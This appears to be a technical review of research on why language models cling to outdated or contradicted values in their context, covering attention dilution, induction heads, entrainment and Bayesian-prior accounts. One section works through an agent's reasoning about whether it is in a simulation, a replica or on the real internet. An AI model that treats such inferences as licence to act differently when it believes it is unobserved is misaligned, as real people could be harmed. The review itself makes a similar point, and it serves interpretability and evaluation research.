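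In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value in the same stream. Accuracy on the latest value was 94% with three values per category. With 300, it fell to 3%, while accuracy on the first value was 25%. Every model did worse on the latest value, but the gap varied widely. On a score that runs to about 188, OpenAI's o1 reached 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus reached 178 and 170. Wang and Sun had found that larger models resisted interference better, but size explained only 6% of the variation among these 39. Guo and colleagues found that models that wrongly gave an old value favoured the most recent one, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found a lean towards the earliest when there were few updates.

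Guo and colleagues then checked whether the models that gave an old value had lost the current one. They trained a probe on the final hidden state just before the model answered. On questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong by giving an old value, the probe still gave the current value an average probability of 85%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 82%. With shuffled labels, the probability never exceeded 6.4%. So the models had taken in the update but failed to select it. *Legible Failures* (2026) reports the same pattern for made-up pairs of names and obligations, where the right pairing was generally still recoverable from the hidden state when the model gave the wrong one.

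Dokme and Heck seem to contradict this, since their probes recovered the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time just before the model acted. The results probably differ because of what the model had been asked by then. Guo and colleagues' question named the variable, while Dokme and Heck's dialogues left the model to decide which requirement to write down first. Once Dokme and Heck supplied the requirement's name, the probes recovered its value 62% to 94% of the time. These results fit Li and colleagues' account of the coin experiments. Models apparently look up a value when they need it instead of keeping a list of current values ready, so they could pick the old value at each lookup.

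Text that comes after an update can also undo it. Guo and colleagues examined 121 failures in Pythia-160M, a very small model. In 39 of them, the model favoured the old value as soon as it had read the update, but in the other 82 it switched to the old value only later. Replacing the update's attention keys with keys from a successful run fixed 93% of the failures if the question came immediately, but 9% if the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, came first. Larger models made too few errors in this test for the same analysis, but Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar sensitivity in another test. It gave an old value 15% of the time when a reminder that the value was outdated came far from the question, and 37% when the same reminder was close. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either case.

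Unlike all these streams, the office correspondence repeats one old date instead of listing hundreds of different ones. Guo and colleagues tested a single repetition, a later message in which the user was "still thinking about" the old value. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 85% of these dialogues, but in only 17% when neutral text replaced the message. Most of that effect came from the ambiguous wording, since the rate was 26% when the message said the old value was no longer current.

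### What unrevised states leave unexplained

A leftover pull towards an earlier value doesn't always change the answer. If the odds would otherwise favour Monday by 1,000 to 1, a pull of 2.3 nats towards Thursday reduces them to 100 to 1, and the model still outputs Monday. If the odds would otherwise be only 3 to 1, the same pull puts Thursday ahead by more than 3 to 1. Ding measured the pull against a control, so the results don't show how often a model would name the wrong day. Ding's conclusion that eight of nine models "still prefer" a value that has been corrected is therefore stronger than the results support.

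Models also make the opposite mistake and abandon an earlier answer that is still correct. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, ten models had to choose a candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. They all chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the candidate's priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, the models correctly kept that candidate only 46.7% of the time. The cache still held the states for the candidate's score and the model's earlier answer, which suggests that stored states don't always hold a model to its first reading.

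Writing out a short reason first raised that figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. When a model reasons, it produces new tokens after the correction, and their states can combine information from everything before them. If the office assistant writes "the move is now on the 21st" before it starts the checklist, it can draw on that sentence in later lines instead of reconciling page 39 with the pages before it.

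Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, got a similar benefit without any reasoning by giving the model the whole prompt twice. The first copy's states don't change, but the model computes the second copy's states with access to the full text. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and never fell significantly. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. Repetition made little difference when the model reasoned step by step, which Leviathan and colleagues attribute to such reasoning often beginning with a restatement of the prompt. Their tests were ordinary questions without corrections, so they show that computing states with access to the full text helps, but not that a second copy would make a model stop using an old date.

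New text doesn't always override the old entries. In one of the tests by Guo and colleagues, 256 old values preceded the current one. GPT-4o, allowed a sentence of reasoning, gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reason at much greater length, answered all 36 correctly. Wang and Sun had found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones, but they ended their experiments in May 2025 and asked for 46 answers at once instead of one.

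Later models still often failed on much harder records. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, then asked what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of 40 logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 18, although nine of Opus's failures were answers that ran out of space. Both were always right when given the final contents of the slots. Each operation depends on the ones before it, so a model can fail by losing track of a single move, even if no old value influences its answer.

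## How attention divides between agreeing and conflicting text

Even when a model's stored states contain the up-to-date value, the outdated one can have more influence on a later token. A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the many mentions of 14 March is unavailable for the manager's sentence.

### One token against a thousand

For each token, an attention head computes a query, a vector that it compares with the key of every position so far. If these vectors have length *D*, the score of position *t*, its weight and the head's output are

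$$s_t=\frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{D}},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}},\qquad o=\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

where *q* is the query and *k* and *v* are the keys and values. Only differences between scores matter. A position that scores one point higher than another gets *e* times its weight, or about 2.7 times.

Suppose *n* tokens that support the established reading all score 0, and one conflicting token scores *d*. The conflicting token's share of the weight is then

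$$\frac{e^d}{n+e^d}$$

| Agreeing tokens | Share of the conflicting token if *d* = 4 | Score it needs to match all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 35% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 6.9 |
| 27,000 | 0.2% | 10.2 |

A score of 4 gives the conflicting token 55 times the weight of any single agreeing token, but a thousand agreeing tokens together still get 95% of the attention. To match *n* agreeing tokens, the conflicting token needs a score equal to the natural logarithm of *n*, so every tenfold increase in *n* adds 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that the score gap needed to keep attention on a few tokens grows with the logarithm of the text's length. A head can widen that gap only so far. If its scores always lie between −σ and σ, the gap is at most 2σ, and *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*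 (2023) shows that such a head can no longer concentrate on one token once the text is around *e*^(2σ) tokens long.

This effect, called dilution, does not depend on contradiction. The share would still be 5% if the thousand tokens were about an unrelated subject. Agreeing text differs from such filler because its values all push the output towards the same answer.

The calculation also exaggerates the problem for the office correspondence, because trained heads don't give every token the same score. Suppose a head responds to dates, the correspondence contains thirty mentions of 14 March that score 0, and the other 27,000 tokens score −8. Together, those other tokens carry only as much weight as about nine tokens scoring 0 (27,000 × *e*^(−8)), so the manager's "21st", which still scores 4, gets 58% of the weight. The conflicting token's share depends mainly on how many tokens score nearly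 as high as it does, which may be far fewer than the context contains.

Some attention goes to neither the agreeing nor the conflicting text, because models often send spare attention to the first few tokens, known as attention sinks. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that only 13.5% of attention went to the content of the context after ordinary fine-tuning, and 41.4% after training designed to raise that share. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that losing half the attention to sinks hurts more in a long text, where each useful token's share is already small. But a sink takes attention from both agreeing and conflicting text, so it leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

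Attention weight also doesn't reliably show how much a token influences the output, since the output depends on the values too. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* notes that a layer can learn to cancel the values of tokens it should ignore, in which case dilution need not affect the final prediction. In Yang and Jia's experiment on retractions, the values mattered more than the weights.

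### Dilution in a working model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they had trained to name the document that answers a question. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents in the context to 0.2% with 10,000, or about a million tokens.

In one late layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%. The total output shrank by only about a third, so the layers above still received a signal of similar size, but almost all of it came from irrelevant documents. Even so, with 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer ranked the relevant document first for 33% of questions, while the combined scores of all the heads ranked it first for only 6%.

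The model had trained on sets of 256 documents, so unfamiliar length could explain part of the collapse. To test dilution more directly, the researchers trained a version that multiplies every score by *s* log *N*, where *N* is the number of documents and *s* is a constant. If the relevant document scores Δ above the rest, its share becomes roughly

$$\frac{N^{s\Delta}}{N+N^{s\Delta}}=\frac{1}{1+N^{1-s\Delta}}$$

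which no longer shrinks as *N* grows, provided that *s*Δ is greater than one. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose to about 17%, close to the 20% of a conventional search model built from the same base. This is good evidence that dilution caused much of the loss. Yet the relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in that late layer, up from 0.18%, so a small share can be enough for a correct answer.

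Gollapudi and colleagues found a similar decline in Gemini 3 Flash, from 95.0% to 16.2%, though they could not examine the model's internals. In all these tests, the competing documents were unhelpful, but none was included to support a different answer.

### Heads that copy what came next

Induction heads are the best-understood example of specialisation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A appears again, an induction head attends to B and makes it more likely to come next.

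*What Survives the Reset* (2026) traces the steps on the sequence "a b c a b". At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the preceding token and stores which token it was, so the state of "c" records that "b" came before it. At the final "b", the query of a head in a later layer matches that record. The later head attends to "c" and copies it to the output, so the model predicts "c".

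When the office assistant writes "The move is on", those words match every earlier line where they were followed by "14 March", but not the manager's "we are now looking at the 21st". *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that attention heads give more weight to longer matches, which would put the manager's sentence at a further disadvantage. Models can find an item without shared wording, but in the same paper this depended heavily on distance. When a question described an item in entirely different content words, models answered correctly at least nine times in ten if the item was a thousand tokens back, and almost never if it was 32,000 tokens back. The manager's sentence, on page 39 of 40, is about a thousand tokens from the end, but a conflicting input in a long agent task can easily be much further away.

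Repetition gives induction heads more to match. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that switching from natural to repeated text moved the behaviour of these heads further from its average than that of any other heads. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in the English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the likelier it is to occur again. Favouring repeated words therefore helps a model with its training task of predicting text, even when repetition isn't evidence of which claim is true.

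The effect on answers can be large. Fouilhé and colleagues also tried repeating their false sentence about a country's capital before asking the question. With one extra copy, every Pythia model preferred the false answer 85% to 97% of the time, even though immediately repeating a sentence adds no new evidence. Four or eight copies had little further effect.

Fouilhé and colleagues also placed the false sentence among true ones of the same form about other countries. Pythia-1.4B preferred the false answer 29.6% of the time when the false sentence came first, and 7.8% when it was in the middle. The other sentences didn't contradict it, so sharing its form was enough to weaken its effect. Another of their results is harder to explain by induction. Pythia-2.8B preferred the false answer 92.5% of the time when a passage about plant cells separated the false sentence from the question, but only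 40.7% when the sentence came immediately before the question. They note that a model that simply preferred recent matches would do the reverse.

Switching off induction heads shows that they matter, but not that they work alone. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that switching off 1% of them substantially reduced a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), switching off the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Switching off the feed-forward network in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

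When some induction heads are switched off, the remaining parts of a model may also compensate. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching off the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetitive output, but switching off more brought some of the repetition back. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that found two parallel mechanisms for repetition, only one of which is tied to learning from the context.

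### Any word in the context becomes likelier

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to output words that appeared earlier in its context, even without the repeated cue that induction needs. When the researchers put the single word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". True sentences about other topics had the same effect in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters.

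A word that would otherwise have had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% typically became 10 to 100 times as likely. Even a hundredfold rise leaves such a word at 10% or less, so an irrelevant word will rarely become the answer, but a plausible one can. After "Iraq is located on the continent of Asia", Llama-3.1-8B ranked Asia above Europe as the continent of Greece. False sentences had a stronger effect than true ones, even though the question was about something else.

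To find the attention heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads and trained the switches to favour the correct answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, the training selected 36 heads. One prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. With the 36 heads off, Berlin fell from second to 53rd among the model's candidate answers, and Moscow fell from fourth to 68th. Performance on other tasks changed little.

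Turning off the heads did more than undo the distraction. On average, the correct capital's logit (the score that a model converts into a probability for its next token) was 10.8 higher than the distracting capital's with no context, and 7.7 higher with a distracting context. With the heads off and the context still there, it was 13.2 higher. Since the training rewarded any increase in this gap, the 36 heads may include some that favour the wrong capital for reasons other than the distracting context.

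Niu and colleagues found a different set of heads for each kind of question and concluded that the heads are task-specific. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search on 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and capitals or parts and wholes, and found a common core. Of the 80 heads that worked best across all the relations, 75 also appeared in at least one search on a single relation. Switching off all 80 recovered more than all of the average loss from the distractor, while switching off rarely selected heads recovered only 8% of it.

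Whole sentences also become more likely when they appear in the context. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found this in 26 models with up to 72 billion parameters. In the six models whose attention heads they searched, putting a sentence in the context made each of its tokens about 7.5 times as likely on average. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of the heads reduced this to about three times, but also lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on questions without a distracting context. Switching off the same number of random heads left the effect unchanged.

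It is unclear whether larger models are less prone to this. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost that a false statement gave to its own answer fell with size from 9.7 logits to 2.3, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Liu and Chu found a much gentler decline overall, and the boost to false statements grew slightly with size. They tested newer models and scored whole sentences, and either difference could explain why their results differ.

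In the office checklist, entrainment should make both dates more likely than a date nobody mentioned, because both appear in the correspondence. It would favour 14 March only if repeated mentions strengthen the effect or if the model handles the two sentences differently. These studies compared a word in the context with an answer from the model's parametric knowledge, and did not compare two answers that both appear in the context.

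### Context heads and memory heads

Researchers studying context–memory conflict at first hoped to find separate attention heads for context and memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) recounts how Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) identified specific heads behind a model's choice between copying a false capital from the context and recalling the true one from memory. In 2024, Jin and colleagues identified "context heads" and "memory heads" and switched off one group or the other to control which answer a model gave.

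Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that these labels depend on the prompt. They contradicted facts such as capitals and book authors with either a single false sentence or a coherent false paragraph. In a Gemma model with about two billion parameters, two of the four heads that looked most like memory heads in the single-sentence test acted as context heads when the model read a paragraph. Switching off one of those two heads raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points after a single sentence and lowered it by 17 after a paragraph.

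Combining too many interventions that helped individually could also reduce the benefit. After a false paragraph, the unaltered model gave the true answer a probability of 3%. Switching off the one head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and switching off the top three raised it to 24%, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 14%. A change in an early layer alters what later heads receive, so those heads may behave differently than they did when the researchers tested them alone.

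They solve this by running the model twice. They use four examples to find a few attention heads that help under every type of conflict, some when amplified and others when suppressed. In the first run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save those heads' outputs. In the second, they add scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same places to amplify heads, or subtract them to suppress heads. Because the saved outputs come from the first run, none of them are affected by the other corrections. The table shows how often the Gemma model gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

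| | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Similar correction in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Correction from a first run | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The method also works in the other direction, raising average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in five tests where the context had the right answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) later applied it to contradictions within a model's parametric knowledge. On invented biographies, the method succeeded 84% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 99% in OPT-2.7B.

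Someone still has to decide in advance which side to strengthen. The intervention doesn't help the model distinguish reliable paragraphs from unreliable ones, and a setting that protects it from false paragraphs would presumably also make it less responsive to true ones. The intervention shows that a few attention heads can shift the balance, but it doesn't show that the original balance was wrong.

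Li, Chen and Tong also explain mathematically why one head can serve both sides. They construct a two-layer model whose second head can copy from the context or recall a stored fact. If *a* is the head's attention score for the token behind each answer and *b* is how strongly that token's value favours the answer, the stored fact wins when

$$e^{a_{\text{memory}}}\,b_{\text{memory}}>e^{a_{\text{context}}}\,b_{\text{context}}$$

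A value that favours the stored fact three times as strongly can therefore outweigh a one-point lead in attention score for the context. In this model, the copying also depends on a head in the first layer. Switching off that head makes the second head recall the stored fact instead of copying from the context. A method that switches off both heads because both looked like context heads also removes the recall. This model is far simpler than a real language model, but it gives a concrete reason why using saved outputs could work better than removing heads.

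### From short prompts to agent transcripts

The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which changing the attention mechanism changed the answer. Most used small models and very short texts.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Models | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Switched off 3% to 11% of heads | Llama-3.1-8B | A distracting sentence and a query |
| Zheng and Shi | Switched off 80 heads | Llama-3.1-8B, with repeats on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | A distracting sentence and a query |
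| Liu and Chu | Switched off 2% to 4% of heads | Six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | A distracting sentence and a question |
| Li, Chen and Tong | Added saved head outputs in a second run | Six models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters | Mostly a false sentence or paragraph and a query |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | Rescaled the attention scores during training | A model of 0.6 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 separate documents |

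An agent's transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool output, along with the agent's own reasoning and earlier conclusions. Only the document experiment came near that length, and its design prevented documents from attending to one another, so the model couldn't use earlier documents to interpret later ones. None of these studies intervened on attention in a model that had already spent many steps acting on one interpretation of its situation. They also mostly measured short factual answers, whereas an agent may write pages of reasoning before it acts.

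With an open-weight agent, researchers could run a direct test by taking a transcript with one conflicting tool output and replacing the agreeing passages with neutral text of the same length. If the agent still ignored the conflicting output, length or distance would be the more likely cause. If it responded, they could restore the agreeing passages and raise only the conflicting output's attention scores, to see whether a larger share of attention is enough.

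For proprietary models, the transcript is a rougher check. An agent that never mentions a conflicting input may have given it almost no attention. One that quotes the input and then explains it away has retrieved it, and the quotation repeats the words near the end of the context. Dilution is then a poor explanation for the final answer, which more likely results from how the model interpreted the input.

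## Inference from a strong prior

A model that has retrieved a conflicting input still has to work out what the input implies about its situation. Many researchers describe this as Bayesian inference about something hidden, such as what kind of document the text belongs to. If they are right, a model that explains the input away may be reasoning correctly from a strong prior. A prior is the set of probabilities the model assigned before the input arrived.

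### Inferring the hidden situation

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this account to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although "a physicist" would also make sense. Training documents rarely list unrelated people like this. But to predict the next word of a biography, a model has to infer that it is reading one, and the same skill lets it infer from two examples that a nationality comes next.

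In the formal version, each hidden concept θ makes its own prediction, and the model averages them:

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{context})=\sum_\theta p(\text{next}\mid\theta,\text{context})\;p(\theta\mid\text{context})$$

Bayes' rule sets the weights. After *n* examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the true one, θ*, is

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{context})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{context})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}$$

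where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If it stays below zero, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the true concept is distinguishable. This means that each example favours it over every rival by more than the error that comes from the prompt's unnatural format. The proof assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly, so it describes an ideal predictor of text, which a real model may or may not resemble.

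Suppose a long context has made one reading a million times more probable than another. Two inputs that are each a hundred times more probable under the other reading would hardly change the output, but a third would make the two readings equally probable. On this account, a model that updates correctly would appear to resist conflicting inputs for a long time and then switch suddenly.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such switches in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes–no questions as, for example, a psychopath would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. Its training had made such answers unlikely, so it started with a prior against them. The probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled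 off, and the researchers fitted it with

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}+a\,m$$

Here *b* is the prior log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, γ is their strength and α is how far the model discounts later ones. The last term is the effect of a steering vector of strength *m*, which shifted the log-odds by a constant amount, as a change of prior would. On data left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. Without steering, the two readings are level at

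$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If α is zero, a prior twice as strong takes twice as many examples to overcome. If α is 0.5, it takes four times as many, and the hundredth example adds only about a twentieth as much as the first. An observer who treated the examples as independent would not discount later ones this way. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match earlier data, so the fit supports additive log-odds but not exact Bayesian updating. The formula also has four adjustable parameters and describes averages over many prompts. More importantly, all the examples in a prompt supported the same persona, so the experiment shows how an established context builds up but not how a conflicting input affects it afterwards.

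### Five surprises and a perfect replica

An AI agent, for example, might be unsure whether it is in a plain simulation, a perfect replica of the real internet, or the real internet. It initially assigns these possibilities probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%. It then makes five independent observations, each four times more probable in a replica or on the real internet than in a plain simulation. Each observation multiplies the weight of both the replica and the real internet by four relative to that of the plain simulation, so after five observations their relative weights have grown by a factor of 1,024.

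| Observations | Plain simulation | Perfect replica | Real internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 43% | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 5% | 48% | 48% |

The agent has updated legitimately on the evidence and nearly ruled out its original belief, yet it still assigns a 52% probability to being in some kind of simulation. More observations of the same sort would never settle the question, because each is equally likely in reality and in a perfect replica. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the two hypotheses are not distinguishable, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value.

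The conclusion therefore depends on the prior probability of a perfect replica. If that prior had been 0.1%, with the real internet's still at 1%, the probability of the real internet after the five observations would be 84%. If the replica's prior had been 10%, it would be 9%. An agent that first thinks of a perfect replica after seeing the evidence can choose whatever prior preserves its conclusion, so the prior has to come from other evidence, such as how often developers build such replicas and what they cost.

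The argument also depends heavily on the replica being perfect. A replica that explains any one surprise fairly well can still explain all five together poorly. Suppose that, compared with a plain simulation, each observation is still four times as probable in reality but only twice as probable in the replica. With the original priors, the posterior probability is then 3% for the replica and 89% for the real internet.

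Even the original result of 48% doesn't justify acting as if the agent were in a simulation, because an action that would harm someone on the real internet would still have about an even chance of doing so.

### Counting a belief as its own evidence

The office assistant can reasonably use its belief that the move is on 14 March to interpret the manager's ambiguous "21st" as the date of the lift inspection. It makes a mistake if it then treats this interpretation as further evidence for 14 March, reasoning that the manager discussed the schedule without changing the move date. The interpretation already depends on the belief, so using it as support would count the belief twice.

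*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* captures this error with its parameter *a*, which is zero for an ideal observer. A positive *a* adds part of the old belief again at every step. Applied to the plain simulation in the example, which starts 49 to 1 ahead of the lifelike possibilities combined, the rule is

$$L_{n+1}=(1+a)\,L_n-\log 4$$

| *a* | Probability of a plain simulation after five observations against it |
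|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 99.7% |

In the last row, five observations against the belief have raised it from 98% to 99.7%. Every contrary observation increases the agent's confidence when *aL* is greater than log 4, which for *a* = 0.4 means odds above 32 to 1, or a belief above about 97%. The same agent changes its mind if it starts below that threshold, so a test that starts from moderate beliefs could miss the error.

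An agent that double-counts and one that updates correctly can both conclude that they are probably in a simulation, but they would assign very different probabilities to the real internet. That probability rises from 1% to 48% with correct updating and falls below 0.2% with *a* = 0.4. Asking the agent for all three probabilities after each observation would distinguish the two cases, provided its stated probabilities reflect what drives its actions.

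In measurements so far, models have given their prior too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* measured this weight, 1 + *a*, at 0.20 to 0.65 on arithmetic problems, where the correct weight is 1. At a weight of 0.4, prior odds of 49 to 1 count as less than 5 to 1. The new input was typically a proposed answer, such as a calculator's report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the right answer is 127. Some models adopted such proposals even after correctly rejecting them in a separate check, and on logic problems they did so 93% to 100% of the time. However, the prior in these tests was the model's own inclination towards an answer, not a long context full of agreeing text.

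Models can also double count evidence when several reports share a source, as with the hundred forms that a clerk copied from one sheet. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources, told them how reliable the reports were and how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, and calculated the correct answer. Each report was 65% reliable. At that reliability, three agreeing reports from one source should count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

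An instruction to count each source once is therefore right only for copies. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, about as much as an ideal observer's would if it followed the instruction, so their answers without it must already have been close to correct. GPT-6 Luna matched the rule in only 165 cases, yet its answers improved slightly. A general warning against double counting can thus make a good reasoner less accurate, and there is no sign in these results that the strongest models need one when the prompt includes the probabilities.

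### When the prior comes from training

Parametric knowledge gives a model a prior that doesn't need to be in the prompt, and the strength of that prior should depend on how often a fact appeared in training. Jeripity Venkata estimated that frequency for 450 facts from views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. The table shows how often models accepted a sentence that contradicted one of these facts.

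| Model | Well-known fact, sentence alone | Obscure fact, after the model's own answer | Well-known fact, after the model's own answer | All facts, told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
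| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

After giving their own answers, models resisted contradiction more on well-known facts than on lesser-known ones, as expected if their priors about those facts are stronger, although the difference was negligible in Gemini. In a variant where the prompt merely reported the model's earlier answer, Llama accepted the contradiction 83% of the time when that answer was wrong and 57% when it was right.

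The first column is harder to explain with a prior about the facts. Four of the models accepted nearly every contradiction of a well-known fact when it came alone, although they presumably knew the facts just as well. A plausible explanation is that the model also has to infer what the user is asking. A statement followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, where the right answer is whatever the statement says. The last column supports this, because a different instruction changed the answers far more than how well known the fact was. But the new instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, which is evidence about its reliability. Either way, how often a model follows a document is a poor measure of what it believes.

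In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested this more directly by changing the task while keeping the contradictions the same. They extended their earlier experiments on answering only from a passage to six models, including GPT-5.2. When a model only had to copy a sentence out of the passage, contradictions made little difference. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Its own knowledge also interfered when it had to answer only from the passage, where it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage.

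An ideal observer would also take a plausible claim more seriously than an absurd one. The plausible contradictions came from questions with more than one defensible answer, so GPT-5.2 may have had reason to change its answer. It still failed to follow the instruction to ignore the passage.

Sun and colleagues also compared repeating a passage that contradicted the model's view with adding an explanation of why it did. On questions that called for both sides, when neither was added, 23% of the mistakes consisted of giving only the contradicting answer. The share was still 23% with an explanation, but 48% with a repeated passage of similar length. Repetition reduced the total number of errors but skewed the rest towards the repeated answer, which the explanation did not do even though it might contain actual evidence.

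A grader's stored knowledge can also distort measurements of how faithfully a model follows its context. When grading an answer that accurately reported a passage's advice to polish a decayed tooth with sandpaper, GPT-4o rejected it because the advice was dangerous. Errors like this make the tested model look less faithful to its context than it is.

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), the measured effect of false inputs depended on which model graded the results. Nine open-weight models turned structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some inputs were true, and others had names, places or dates swapped. Kimi K3 graded each sentence's faithfulness to its input from 1 to 5, and scored sentences from false inputs only 0.049 points lower than those from true inputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same sentences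 and put the difference at 0.177. On a sample that the researchers had not used to tune the grading instructions, Kimi agreed with human graders far more closely than DeepSeek did, scoring 0.71 against 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Even the smaller figure may be too large. Kimi's grades were more generous than the human graders' by 0.35 points on true inputs and 0.16 on false ones. That 0.19-point difference is about four times the effect the grades were supposed to measure.

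I wouldn't take this as evidence that stored knowledge rarely interferes, though, because the models knew little about these local subjects. The best of them correctly classified only 54% of the inputs as true, swapped or fictional, compared with about a third for guessing. Many of the false inputs therefore probably contradicted nothing the models knew. Writing out a supplied fact is also close to copying, the task on which Sun and colleagues found little effect. A model that did know the fact could still override the input. When given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620.

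### A limit on repetition

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, found that language models neither treat repeated copies of a sentence as independent evidence nor ignore every copy after the first. If a model treated the copies as independent, its log-odds would rise in proportion to their number, and enough copies would overturn any prior. An ideal observer who knew that they were copies would update only on the first.

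One proof covers prompts in which a question is followed by many copies of the same assertion. As the number of copies goes to infinity, the final hidden state approaches a limit that depends on the question. Enough repetition will change the model's answer if that limit favours the asserted answer, but otherwise no amount will. The proof applies to models that encode word order by rotating the query and key vectors, as most current ones do. The rotations make attention scores rise and fall with distance within a fixed range, so their average over a very long run of copies becomes stable.

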